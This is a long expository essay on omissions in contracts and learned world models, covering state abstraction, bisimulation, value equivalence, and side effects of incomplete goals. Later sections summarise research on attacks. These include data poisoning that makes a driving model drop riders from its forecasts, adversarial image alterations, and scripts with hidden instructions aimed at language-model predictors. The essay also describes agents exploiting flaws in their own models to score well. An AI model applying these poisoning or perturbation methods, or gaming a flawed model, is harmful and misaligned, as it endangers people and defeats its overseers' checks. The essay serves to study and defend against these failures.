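So far the unaware party has taken each offer at face value. A more careful one might ask why the other side is making it. *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (2013) gives the example of a university recruiting a professor. The standard contract includes campus housing and is worth 1 to each side, and the professor's best alternative is also worth 1. The university then offers a new kind of post. The professor takes the housing for granted and values the post at 2. But the university can withdraw housing from this kind of post, which would give the university 2 and the professor 0.

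A trusting professor accepts and loses. A more suspicious one notices that the new post appears to reduce the university's payoff from 1 to 0. Either the university has made a mistake, or the post is a trap that relies on something the professor has missed. Let ρ be the probability the professor assigns to a trap. Accepting gives the professor 2 if the university has made a mistake and 0 if the post is a trap, so the professor accepts if 2(1 − ρ) ≥ 1, that is, if ρ ≤ 1/2.

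The professor can also think harder before signing. Suppose this gives a chance c of spotting a trap, at a cost of c²/2, and that the professor takes the alternative after spotting one. The expected payoff is:

ρc + 2(1 − ρ) − c²/2

This payoff is highest when c = ρ, so the professor thinks harder the more likely a trap seems. The payoff is then at least 1 for any ρ up to 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Being able to think therefore lets the professor consider some offers that would otherwise be too risky. It also makes traps less attractive to the university. If the university's payoff is −1 when the professor walks away, it benefits from setting a trap only if ρ is at most one third.

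This defence works only when the exploitative contract looks suspicious. Auster shows that, under fairly weak conditions, the contract that exploits the manager is also the one that would be best for the owner if the manager's picture of the world were complete. A manager who asks why the owner would offer it therefore finds a good explanation and signs.

### Reading the contract against its author

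Courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party who wrote it, a doctrine called *contra proferentem*. For insurance policies, the usual justification is that this encourages insurers to write clearly. Board and Chung (2022), in *Object-Based Unawareness*, reply that insurers already have that incentive, because they can charge more for a clearer policy, which is worth more to customers.

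Board and Chung find no systematic advantage in favouring the customer when both parties have thought of the same things. Suppose a basement may be under deep water or just wet, and people disagree about whether a wet basement is "flooded". Flood insurance pays in both cases if courts favour the customer, but only for deep water if they favour the insurer. The narrower cover is better for a homeowner who suffers a loss only from deep water and doesn't want to pay for more. Each doctrine allows some policies that the other doesn't, and the number of distinct sets of circumstances a policy can cover is the same under both.

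The doctrine also has no advantage if reading the policy reminds customers of things they had forgotten. It matters when they still don't understand what is covered after reading it. Pet insurance policies list diseases such as balanoposthitis and tracheobronchitis, and most owners don't know what these are. An owner who can't tell two diseases apart should expect the insurer to have listed whichever is cheaper to cover. If the insurer can always find a disease that will never lead to a payment, no worthwhile insurance is possible.

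Suppose the owner needs money only in bad years, and the policy can name condition A or condition B, neither of which the owner recognises. The policy's terms can be read in two ways for each condition. If courts choose the reading that favours the owner, A pays in bad years and B pays every year. Substituting B would cost the insurer more, so the owner can safely buy a policy on A without knowing what A is. If courts choose the reading that favours the insurer, A never pays and B pays only in good years. The insurer would then name A, and the owner is right not to buy.

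The argument supports the doctrine for customers who know there are things they haven't heard of and can reason about the insurer's motives. It gives much weaker support in the case of Auster's manager, who doesn't suspect that there are such things. The doctrine also applies only to ambiguous terms, and a contract can be clear about what it covers while leaving out the event that matters.

### How much people allow for what is missing

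A person who finds nothing odd in an offer can still allow for having missed something. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people do this in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed participants a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how often each one caused the failure. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, and a catch-all for all other problems. Participants who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8 per cent of failures to the catch-all.

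Other participants saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. The first group had assigned 39 per cent of failures to those three branches, so the catch-all should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose to only 14. When the experimenters instead left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, the catch-all should have been 61.1 per cent, but people gave it 22.7. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to omissions. Splitting a branch in two made people consider it more important.

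Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found a similar effect among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. Hirt and Castellan (1988) offered a different explanation for at least part of it. Someone who sees no branch for the battery may count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system, which makes the catch-all too small even though the person hasn't forgotten about batteries.

Still, the participants had an easier task than Auster's manager or the owner of the insured pet. They knew that batteries go flat, the diagram included a reminder that there were other causes, and nobody stood to gain when they overlooked the missing branches.

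## How learned world models settle what to represent

A learned world model contains no readable list of what it represents, unlike a fault tree, a contract or a set of axioms. It consists of a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted. What it leaves out depends on its training data, architecture and training objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. Nobody writes down the resulting boundary of relevance, and often nobody chose it.

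A learned world model predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward from the current state and action (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *World Models*). The state is usually latent, meaning that a network called an encoder computes it from what the agent observes. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) uses an encoder that reduces a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, about 150,000 numbers, to 192 numbers. A planner that works from those 192 numbers can't take account of anything the encoder leaves out.

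A learned world model can omit a fact because its training data contains no events that reveal it. Suppose a robot learns from recordings in which people always steered around a vase. The recordings are consistent with vases being either breakable or indestructible. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) makes the general point that a model trained only on observed events may learn which of them occur together without learning what would happen if the agent acted differently.

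Architecture can have a similar effect. An encoder that processes one frame at a time can't record how fast a ball is rolling, because a single frame doesn't show speed. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) describes such a failure to capture velocity in a family of recent models. The data and architecture limit what a model can represent, and the objective largely determines what it keeps within those limits.

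### What an abstraction may merge

A state abstraction is a function φ that treats different states as one. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), an agent that decides using φ can't tell s₁ from s₂. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise five kinds of abstraction from a classification they published in 2006. The kinds differ in what two states must have in common before the agent may merge them.

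The strictest kind preserves rewards and transitions, and computer scientists call it bisimulation. It may merge s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every abstract state x:

R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a)

P(φ(s′) = x | s₁,a) = P(φ(s′) = x | s₂,a)

Here R is the expected reward and s′ is the next state. The two states must have the same expected reward and lead to the same groups of states with the same probabilities.

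A looser abstraction than bisimulation preserves only optimal action values. Q*(s,a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. This abstraction may merge s₁ and s₂ if Q*(s₁,a) = Q*(s₂,a) for every action. Suppose one door leads to a room worth 5, and another leads with equal probability to a room worth 0 or a room worth 10. The optimal action values are the same in front of both doors, so this abstraction may merge those two states. Bisimulation may not, because the doors lead to different rooms. An agent that later has to avoid risk would need to tell the two states apart.

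Walsh and colleagues report that planning with either kind gives a policy that is also optimal in the original problem. That isn't true of every abstraction. In their example, a state has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. The colour affects the cost of one action, so an abstraction that preserves optimal action values keeps X, Y and the colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value keeps X and Y. One that preserves only the best action keeps only X, and planning with it can give a worse policy.

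All these guarantees concern the reward that the designer specified at the start. They say nothing about a reward that someone changes later.

### The robot and the vase

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its charger and loses 1 for each move. The direct route takes two moves but knocks over a vase, which a four-move detour avoids. A full description of the state includes the robot's position and whether the vase is broken. The reward never depends on the vase, and the broken pieces don't get in the robot's way.

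Suppose two states have the robot in the same position, but the vase is intact in one and broken in the other. Every action earns the same reward in both and takes the robot to the same next position. If the abstract states are the positions, both conditions for bisimulation hold, so the abstraction may merge the two states. The optimal action values are also equal. The merged model has half as many states and predicts reward perfectly, with 8 points for the direct route and 6 for the detour.

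Now the owner adds a penalty of 5 points for breaking the vase:

| | Direct route | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 6 | direct |
| Penalty, vase intact | 3 | 6 | detour |
| Penalty, vase already broken | 8 | 6 | direct |

The better route now depends on whether the vase is intact, but the robot's merged state is the same either way, so the robot has to choose the same route in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Any penalty for side effects has this problem when the model no longer contains the thing affected. The owner could instead penalise driving through the vase's spot, but the owner would have to supply the location because the model doesn't include it, and someone may move the vase.

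R1 at least had the bomb's position in its memory and failed to use it. This robot has nothing to use.

Bisimulation allows a model to merge states that differ only in whether the vase is broken, but doesn't require the merger, since a model that keeps the vase also satisfies the definition. If the pieces could puncture the robot's tyres, the model would have to keep the vase, because breaking it would change where the robot ends up. Otherwise the vase takes up space in the model without improving its score.

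### Models that only have to get values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to whole models. Let v be a function that assigns a number to each state, and π a policy, which selects actions. The Bellman operator combines the next reward with the value of wherever the agent ends up:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s,a) + γ v(s′)]

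For a given policy and function, the Bellman update adds the expected immediate reward to γ times the function's expected value at the next state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if this update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

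In the vase problem, suppose the set of functions consists of every v that depends only on the robot's position. A model in which the vase is indestructible and a model in which it breaks at random are then both value equivalent to the real world for every policy, because v(s′) does not depend on the vase. Adding a function that is 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken rules out both models.

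Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. With ten positions, the vase problem has 20 states, so their result guarantees the true model if there are 20 independent functions and enough policies to cover every action. But at most ten independent functions can depend on position alone.

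The case for value equivalence is that a model with limited capacity can't get everything right, so it should be accurate about what the agent will use. Grimm and colleagues show that the standard method, which picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, can select a model that gives wrong values even when one that gives the right values is available. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports earlier findings that value-equivalent models can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity. If the reward covers everything that matters, it is good engineering to leave the vase out of the model when it doesn't affect the reward.

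Training on many tasks can make the reward more complete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a generalist agent's aim as high reward averaged over many environments and tasks. A robot that sometimes has to put flowers in the vase needs to know whether the vase is intact. But this protects only the things that some task depends on, so whoever chooses the tasks sets the boundary of relevance, much as the author of a logical theory does by choosing its fluents.

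### Reconstructing what the camera sees

One alternative to predicting reward is to train the model to reproduce its observations. Dreamer, a widely used series of world models, does this by decoding each latent state back into an image. In theory this keeps the vase, because a model that predicted every camera image perfectly would have to record any vase in view. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging State and History Representations* that an abstraction sufficient for predicting rewards and observations also satisfies the conditions for bisimulation, and that bisimulation preserves optimal action values. Neither implication holds in reverse.

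Learned world models don't give priority to what matters for the task. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that training a model to reconstruct its observations encourages it to keep information from the whole image, whether or not that information is relevant for control. A moving background may fill most of the image, while a small object that matters for the task contributes few pixels to the reconstruction error. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on reconstruction recovered a hidden signal only when its latent state was nearly as large as the observation. A model trained to predict how its latent state changes over time recovered the signal but reconstructed the observation very poorly. A model trained on both objectives did well at recovering the signal and reconstructing the observation.

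Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, tested Dreamer on three simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah run. With a plain background, Dreamer did as well as two methods that don't reconstruct images. With coloured balls moving behind the cheetah, its reward levelled off far below that of the better of the two. With ordinary video as the background, Dreamer made no significant progress on any task. Each result came from only three training runs, and the experiments used an older version of the architecture.

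A designer can also choose which part of the image the model learns to reproduce. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), a model trained to reconstruct whole images reproduced a distracting background video in detail. When the training error was restricted to a mask over the robot, the model showed the robot sharply and everything else as a blurred texture. This helps if the rest is only a distraction, but the model would also blur a vase outside the mask.

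### Predicting reward

Other systems make little or no attempt to reproduce images. MuZero, which learned to play Go and Atari games without access to their rules, predicts only the quantities its planner uses. Kim places MuZero and the later systems EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 near the selective end of a spectrum that starts with faithful reconstruction. According to Ni and colleagues, MuZero is trained to predict rewards and values, but its latent state isn't required to predict the next one. EfficientZero and the original TD-MPC add that requirement, which makes their representations a form of bisimulation.

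Recording coloured balls in the background does not improve a model's score on these objectives, and neither does recording the vase.

### Predicting in a learned feature space

Many recent systems predict encodings rather than pixels or reward. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, encodes the current image and the next one, and learns to predict the second encoding from the first. Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies this to video, and LeWorldModel, a small system from 2026, applies it to robot control. The approach lets the model ignore unpredictable detail such as the movement of leaves. However, Zhu points out that it has a trivial solution in which the encoder gives the same output for every image, so the model predicts perfectly but is useless.

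LeWorldModel prevents complete collapse by forcing its latent states to spread out, but this doesn't determine what information they encode. *MotionJEPA* (2026) warns that avoiding complete collapse doesn't ensure that a model keeps everything relevant to its task. Backgrounds are easy to predict because they hardly change. In the extreme case, which *H-JEPA* (2026) defines as slow-feature collapse, the encoder's output depends only on the background and therefore stays constant throughout an episode.

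Byrd and colleagues disrupted one such model, LeWorldModel, by adding two coloured rectangles to its training images. The rectangles moved along the edges of the image and never covered the task. LeWorldModel's developers had reported success rates without rectangles of 86 per cent on a task where a thin arm reaches for a target and 96 per cent on one where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. With the rectangles, those rates were 7 per cent and 1 per cent. Byrd and colleagues then trained a separate network to reconstruct images from the latent states of the model trained on the arm task, and the arm was missing from the reconstructions.

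Their own system splits the latent state into a "controllable" part and an "uncontrollable" part, and the planner uses only the first. Training requires the system to recover the robot's action from changes in the controllable part, and penalises it if the action can also be recovered from the uncontrollable part. With the rectangles present, this raised the success rate to 48 per cent on the arm task and 87 per cent on the block task. Without them, the success rate on the arm task was 61 per cent, well below LeWorldModel's.

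Surprisingly, the system did worse on the block task without rectangles, at 78 per cent. Byrd and colleagues suspect that training forces both parts of the latent state to contain something, and that some information about the block ended up in the part the planner ignores because the plain scene has nothing uncontrollable to put there. If they are right, the architecture itself moved useful information outside the boundary.

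They also assume that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, and they acknowledge that a person working next to the robot would violate this assumption. The vase ought to count as controllable because the robot can break it. But the arm's own movement usually reveals which action the robot took, so training the encoder to recover the action does little to make it record the vase.

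*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) uses bisimulation to address the background problem. It builds on DINO-WM, a world model that relies on a fixed image encoder trained on a large collection of pictures. DINO-WM failed to reach its goal in a simple maze after the background was changed. *JEPA-Bisim* adds an encoder that learns to place two states close together if they develop in similar ways, and this made the model more robust to such changes.

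This method is based on bisimulation metrics, which define the distance between two states as the difference in their rewards plus γ times the distance between their successors. Let D be the largest distance between any two states that differ only in the vase, and let γ be 0.9. If the robot's policy ignores the vase, the reward difference is zero and the successors differ at most in the vase, so D is at most 0.9D and must therefore be zero. Toso and colleagues drop the reward term, so even a reward for protecting the vase could not separate the two states.

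They describe the features they want to suppress as slowly changing and irrelevant to the task. A vase on the floor fits that description until the robot hits it.

### Symbolic and learned closure compared

Someone writing logical axioms can forget the vase just as easily. The two kinds of closure differ mainly in how people find an omission and what they can do about it.

Axioms are easier to inspect than learned models. Someone who reads the axiom for the bomb on the wagon can see that, in the model, only carrying moves the bomb. With a learned model, researchers have to train another network to see what the latent states contain, as Byrd and colleagues did for the arm. Anyone who looks at the pictures from such a test can notice that an arm is missing, but someone has to think of vases to test for one. Large sets of axioms also become hard to read, so this advantage is greatest for small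 models.

A single new fact can correct a conclusion reached by circumscription, but not a wrong successor state axiom. Most learned world models can't take in a stated fact, so the owner has to collect examples and retrain the model. If the encoder gives intact and broken vases the same code, retraining only the part that predicts the future won't help. Language models are an exception because a user can put the new fact in the prompt, though later answers may not be consistent with it.

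Learned models have an advantage over hand-written theories in vocabulary, because nobody has to declare their fluents and objects in advance. Zhu notes that language models are trained on text that extensively describes events, actions and their consequences. Zhu adds that robot controllers such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, which build on models trained on images and text, cope better with new objects and instructions. A model trained on a large part of the internet has probably learned many exceptions like the block in the pot of paint, including ones no author would think to list. This is a strong argument for broad pretraining, because most failures of hand-written theories in the earlier examples began with something the author forgot.

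Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, accept that language models have this breadth and represent some facts about objects and space. They object that the training objective does not force those representations to stay consistent as events unfold. They turned the written rules of a game into an explicit simulator and trained agents in it. These agents won about 79 per cent of their games, while language models playing from text won 11 per cent and sometimes lost track of the state or made illegal moves. The result supports using an explicit state, but the winning agents had also trained on this particular game, which may explain part of the gap.

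Failures are sometimes easier to see in a symbolic model, as when a robot that has proved a block is red observes that it is blue. Alaswad and colleagues argue similarly that the predictions of any model with an explicit state, learned or not, can be checked against what happens. But this works only for things that the state includes. When the robot breaks a vase that its encoder ignores, the next latent state is exactly what the model predicted, so there is no error to notice. A symbolic theory that omits the vase also produces no error. A model that reconstructs images is more likely to register the damage, because the broken vase at least changes some pixels.

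Good performance can hide an omission too. In one task, Byrd and colleagues turned the camera so that the robot arm was out of view, and its success rate stayed the same. The controller needed only the image of the goal, so the success rate didn't show whether the model could locate the robot.

A language model could also write an explicit world model, which would combine its wide vocabulary with a description that people can read. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tried this with five language models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 world models passed an automatic check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. The usual fault was added structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the description explicitly excluded, and its world model had 101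 states.

In open-ended situations, where the model may reasonably be written in several ways, four of the five language models mostly left things out. On average they included between 21 and 38 per cent of the structure the researchers expected. A reviewer who knows the situation can find these omissions by reading the written model, but the automatic check doesn't look for them, and a planner that receives such a model will treat it as complete.

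## Attacks on what a learned model relies on

A planner usually treats its world model as complete and picks the plan that the model rates highest. If the model is wrong somewhere, the search tends to find the error, and an attacker who can alter the model's data or observations can add more errors. Some of these failures exploit an omission, where the boundary of relevance is too narrow and the model leaves out something that affects the outcome, such as the vase that the robot's encoder ignored. Others exploit a spurious dependence, where the boundary is too wide and the prediction changes with something that doesn't affect the outcome, such as a faint pattern on the wall. Moving the boundary does not fix plain prediction errors, where the model includes the right things but still predicts the wrong result.

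### Planners that exploit their own models

Suppose a model rates 1,000 plans. It rates 990 of them correctly and overrates the other ten by 50 points, so its average error is half a point. A plan picked at random has a one per cent chance of being overrated, but the highest-rated plan is very likely to be one of the ten unless a correctly rated plan is far better than the rest. This can happen without an attacker, and a longer search can make the problem worse by finding more overrated plans.

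In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration with a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a model on 10,000 episodes of random play and trained an agent entirely inside the model. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. One agent averaged 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, where an agent that moved at random averaged 210.

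This agent had trained with the model's randomness set very low, so the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. This is a large omission, because fireballs are the only danger in the game. In other runs the model did produce fireballs, but the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made a forming fireball vanish. This looks more like a spurious dependence, since the player's movements have no such effect in the real game.

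Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random so that a trick relying on one exact flaw would work less reliably. At the best setting, the agent scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the real score fell to 753 because the simulated game became too hard to learn from.

Later methods compare the predictions of several models, or penalise plans that lead to situations where the model is uncertain. These methods help only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, cites research in which uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance.

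Planners still exploit recent models. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a common planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted result is closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. They executed its plan after every round. On a task that involves going through a door between two rooms, the plan worked on 56 per cent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Over the first 30 rounds, the model predicted that the plans were getting steadily closer to the goal. Within those rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but for 64 of them it later replaced the working plan with one that failed.

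Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced this failure rate from 52 to 37 per cent on the door task, but made no difference on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The model's predictions were almost no help in identifying which plans would fail.

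Their remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small separate network to estimate the movement that would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner penalises plans whose movements differ from this estimate. This raised success on the door task from 39 to 76 per cent and added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time on the models they tested.

On the door task, the bad plans exploited training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected positions succeeded 82 per cent of the time, so the problem was mainly a prediction error. The round-trip check would be much less useful if the encoder left out something important. If a plan takes the robot through a vase that the encoder ignores, the robot's predicted movement still matches the planned one, so the check does not penalise the plan.

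### What an outside attacker can change

Wang and colleagues list many things that an attacker may be able to alter, including the training data, the observations that reach the model, its memory, its parameters, the process that ranks plans, the commands sent to the motors, and the records the system later learns from. Some attackers can inspect the model's parameters, while others can only send it inputs and see its outputs. A defence that works against one kind of access may do nothing against another.

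Developers often validate a model by comparing its predictions with recorded events outside its training data. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can do well on this test and still mislead a controller. They cite an experiment in which Lambert and colleagues (2020) altered the last layer of a model used to balance a pole on a cart. Control became substantially worse, but the validation score did not. This can happen because validation averages over all the recorded events, while a planner's choice may depend on a few of them. The experiment required direct access to the model's parameters, so it doesn't show that someone who can only tamper with data could do the same.

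Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, tampered only with data, and the result is the clearest case of an attacker creating an omission. In their driving system, one model predicts the next few video frames and another uses that model's internal representation to choose a path. They added an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet to the earlier frames, but not the later ones, of 5 per cent of the first model's training clips, and the model learned to predict that such riders disappear.

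When a rider of this kind was visible throughout the input, the model left the rider out of its forecast 92.5 per cent of the time. In 90.3 per cent of cases, the path model produced a path that kept going when the car should have slowed, yielded or stopped. Both failures occurred in 86.2 per cent of cases. On ordinary clips, the system performed about as well as one trained on clean data, so routine validation would probably not have revealed the problem. The tests measured proposed paths on recorded video, and the system did not control a real car.

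R1 had the bomb's location but failed to infer that the bomb would move. Similarly, the driving system left the rider out of its forecast even though the rider was in its input. A developer who checked only whether the system could detect riders might therefore find nothing wrong.

A corrupted prediction matters only if the agent uses it. Wang and colleagues describe one robot system in which directly corrupting the predicted future had little effect on the task, because the robot's actions hardly depended on that prediction. Another attack, BadWAM, changed the actions and made the tasks fail while the predicted futures stayed almost the same. A monitor that inspected only the predictions might have missed the attack.

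### Altered images

An attacker can also slightly alter the images a model receives without changing the model itself. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for the most damaging alterations. Its main target was DreamerV3, an agent that learns its behaviour inside a world model. In the strongest attacks on 20 simulated control tasks, no pixel changed by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. The tasks and rewards stayed the same.

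They measured the damage as:

(normal score − score under attack) / (|normal score| + 1)

An agent that scores 900 normally and 300 under attack has a drop of 600/901, or about 0.67. The average drop on the control tasks was 0.68, and the agent's action changed noticeably on 80 per cent of steps. Drops ranged from 0.95 for a hopping robot to 0.15 for one that only had to stand.

On 26 Atari games, the action changed on 66 per cent of steps and the average drop was 1.03. The drop can exceed 1 because some games have negative scores. Private Eye alone had a drop of 7.1, and without it the average is about 0.79. Attacks with randomly chosen settings caused much smaller average drops, 0.45 on Atari and 0.35 on the control tasks. A developer who tried only random settings would greatly overestimate how robust the agent is.

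The altered pixels contain no information about the game, yet they change what the agent does, so the agent's dependence on them is spurious. Attackers may not need access to the camera feed to exploit such a dependence. Wang and colleagues describe physical trials in which Lou and colleagues placed objects near a parked car. The objects changed how a laser scanner registered the car's past motion, which changed the prediction of where the car would go and the resulting driving plan. The researchers evaluated the plans without having a vehicle carry them out.

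Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, examined more closely how altered images mislead a model. One of their attacks makes the encoder's output resemble its output for a different situation, so the model starts its predictions from the wrong place. Another leaves the starting point usable but makes the model predict the wrong effects for actions, for example that moving left will move the robot right. Both assume an attacker with full access to the model's parameters.

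They tested the first attack on r2Dreamer, a relative of Dreamer, by having the model compare two action sequences, one suited to the robot's real situation and the other to the false one. With the altered image, the model scored the wrong sequence higher in 90 per cent of samples on an arm-reaching task, 77 per cent on a walking task and 63 per cent on a pole-balancing task. The second attack hardly worked on r2Dreamer, because the part that predicts the effects of actions doesn't receive the image directly, but it did change the predictions of the other three models they tested. An attempt to use the second attack to corrupt an agent's training was inconclusive.

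Training the predictor to handle altered images helped very little. If an attacker makes the encoder give two situations the same code, no predictor can distinguish them, as with the robot's merged vase states.

Rathbun and colleagues therefore retrained the encoder to give an altered image the same code as the original. The wrong sequence then won in only 15, 7 and 13 per cent of samples on the same three tasks. This retraining excludes the attacker's changes from the boundary, which is the right remedy for a spurious dependence, but it could also create an omission. Their theory assumes that images of different situations always differ by more than an attacker can change. A clear glass vase on a pale floor might alter each pixel by less than that, and the training would then push the encoder to give the floor the same code with or without the vase.

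### Checking a command against its predicted result

Language models can also act as world models for software, predicting what a command will do before an agent runs it on a real computer. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) gives the example of a clean-up script that deletes files in a folder whose location is stored in a variable. The model predicts the script's effect as if the variable exists, as it normally would on a build server. On the agent's machine it doesn't, so the script deletes system programs instead.

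They tested two models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), on 700 short scripts designed to cause mispredictions. They then ran the scripts in an isolated environment with a 30-second limit. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact output for 48 per cent of the scripts and CWM for 23 per cent. The results varied widely with what the scripts tested:

| What the scripts tested | Qwen-AgentWorld, exact output | CWM, exact output | Likely fault |
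|---|---|---|---|
| State of the machine or network | 5% | 11% | Omission |
| Differences between software versions | 41% | 9% | Omission |
| Results that depend on chance or timing | 31% | 9% | Mostly omission of other outcomes |
| Long or unpredictable running times | 48% | 31% | Plain prediction error |
| Very long outputs | 25% | 16% | Plain prediction error |
| Misleading names or structure | 91% | 31% | Spurious dependence |
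| Instructions hidden in the script's text | 96% | 55% | Spurious dependence |

The omissions resemble default reasoning. When a script checked a network connection called eth0, both models predicted that it was working, but the test machine had no such connection. Qwen-AgentWorld's written reasoning referred to what a typical Linux system has. Such a default is reasonable when nobody is trying to exploit it, but an attacker can write a script that is harmless on a typical machine and harmful on the one where it will run.

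Both models' predictions were also too optimistic. They were usually right when a script finished normally, but for the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct exit code (which reports how a program ended) in 49 per cent of cases and CWM in 1 per cent. In a separate test, both underestimated running times in 95 per cent of cases. For one script, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct answer to a calculation that still hadn't finished after an hour on the real machine. Giving the model more information about the machine wouldn't fully solve this, because no program can predict the running time of every other program.

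Misleading names and hidden instructions had little effect on Qwen-AgentWorld, so spurious dependence is a much smaller weakness for it than omission. CWM did worse, but the researchers gave both models a prompt written for Qwen-AgentWorld, which may have put CWM at a disadvantage.

The percentages probably overstate the danger. A prediction counted as wrong if even one character of the output differed, and many such differences would not affect an agent's decision. The study included no agent that acted on the predictions. Imgrund and colleagues deliberately published no complete attack and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a model in this way.

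### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

An attacker can exploit the most easily understood spurious dependence, a model's reliance on irrelevant facts in a question, without access to its parameters or training data. Suppose Ana has five apples and buys three more, and her brother has four pears. If someone asks how many apples Ana has, the answer is eight. A model that answers twelve has added the pears, which are irrelevant to the question.

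*Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) traces this research to 2023, when Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences can make language models much less accurate on school mathematics. That year, Yoran and colleagues found that irrelevant passages from a document search can mislead models that answer questions. Researchers then built larger test sets, including GSM-Symbolic in 2024 and GSM-DC in 2025. Some attributed the failures to models relying on surface features of the text instead of the structure of the problem.

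In a fair test, the distracting material must leave the correct answer unchanged. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) requires this material to fit the topic and style of the problem without suggesting a different answer. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), each added detail contains one number and fits naturally into a school problem written in Bangla. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell significantly with more added details.

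*DAGGER* (2026), which also used problems in Bangla, reports larger effects in small models. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent on one set. Numbers about a related person or thing, like the brother's pears, hurt accuracy the most. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. The models in *DAGGER* were small, and much stronger ones have since replaced the two in *BanglaMATH*, so the results of both papers probably overstate how much an extra number would hurt the best models of late 2026 on school problems.

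The mistake may come partly from school problems, which often include only the numbers needed to solve them. A model that has learned this rule from textbooks will do well until someone adds an irrelevant number.

Reasoning about each number before using it helps, but it takes more time and computation. R2D1 had the same problem when it listed irrelevant implications while the bomb ticked. The reasoning models in *DAGGER* used about 5.2 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the standard models. Removing irrelevant sentences beforehand might take less computation, but the filter would have to judge relevance itself, and if it removed a number the answer depends on, it would replace a spurious dependence with an omission.

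## Side effects on what the goal does not mention

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it and its model is accurate, because its goal leaves out something people care about. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise define a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but its goal did not explicitly prescribe. By this definition, a side effect can be harmful, harmless or welcome.

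In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. They also imagine a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians by driving through puddles without slowing down.

If the car's world model has no variable for wet pedestrians, it cannot predict that the car will splash anyone. Or the model may predict the splash, but the goal counts only travel time. In another of Saisubramanian and colleagues' examples, a robot observes the scratch it made on a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds.

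### Six ways a goal can fall short

Klassen and colleagues list six situations in which a person may give a planner an incomplete goal. A robot that might break a vase on its way across a room can illustrate all of them:

| What goes wrong | Example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't realise that the side effect is possible | Nobody thinks about vases | Goal |
| The person misunderstands the model's terms | The goal protects "small" objects, but the model doesn't class the vase as small | Goal |
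| The person doesn't know which terms the model has | The model has a fluent for broken vases, but the person has never heard of it | Goal |
| The model has no term for the side effect | No fluent records whether the vase is broken | Model |
| The model wrongly predicts that the side effect can't happen | The model treats vases as unbreakable | Model |
| The person expects the planner to use common sense | "Go to the door" seems to imply not breaking anything on the way | Goal |

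If the model treats vases as unbreakable, adding "don't break the vase" to the goal makes no difference, because every plan appears to satisfy it.

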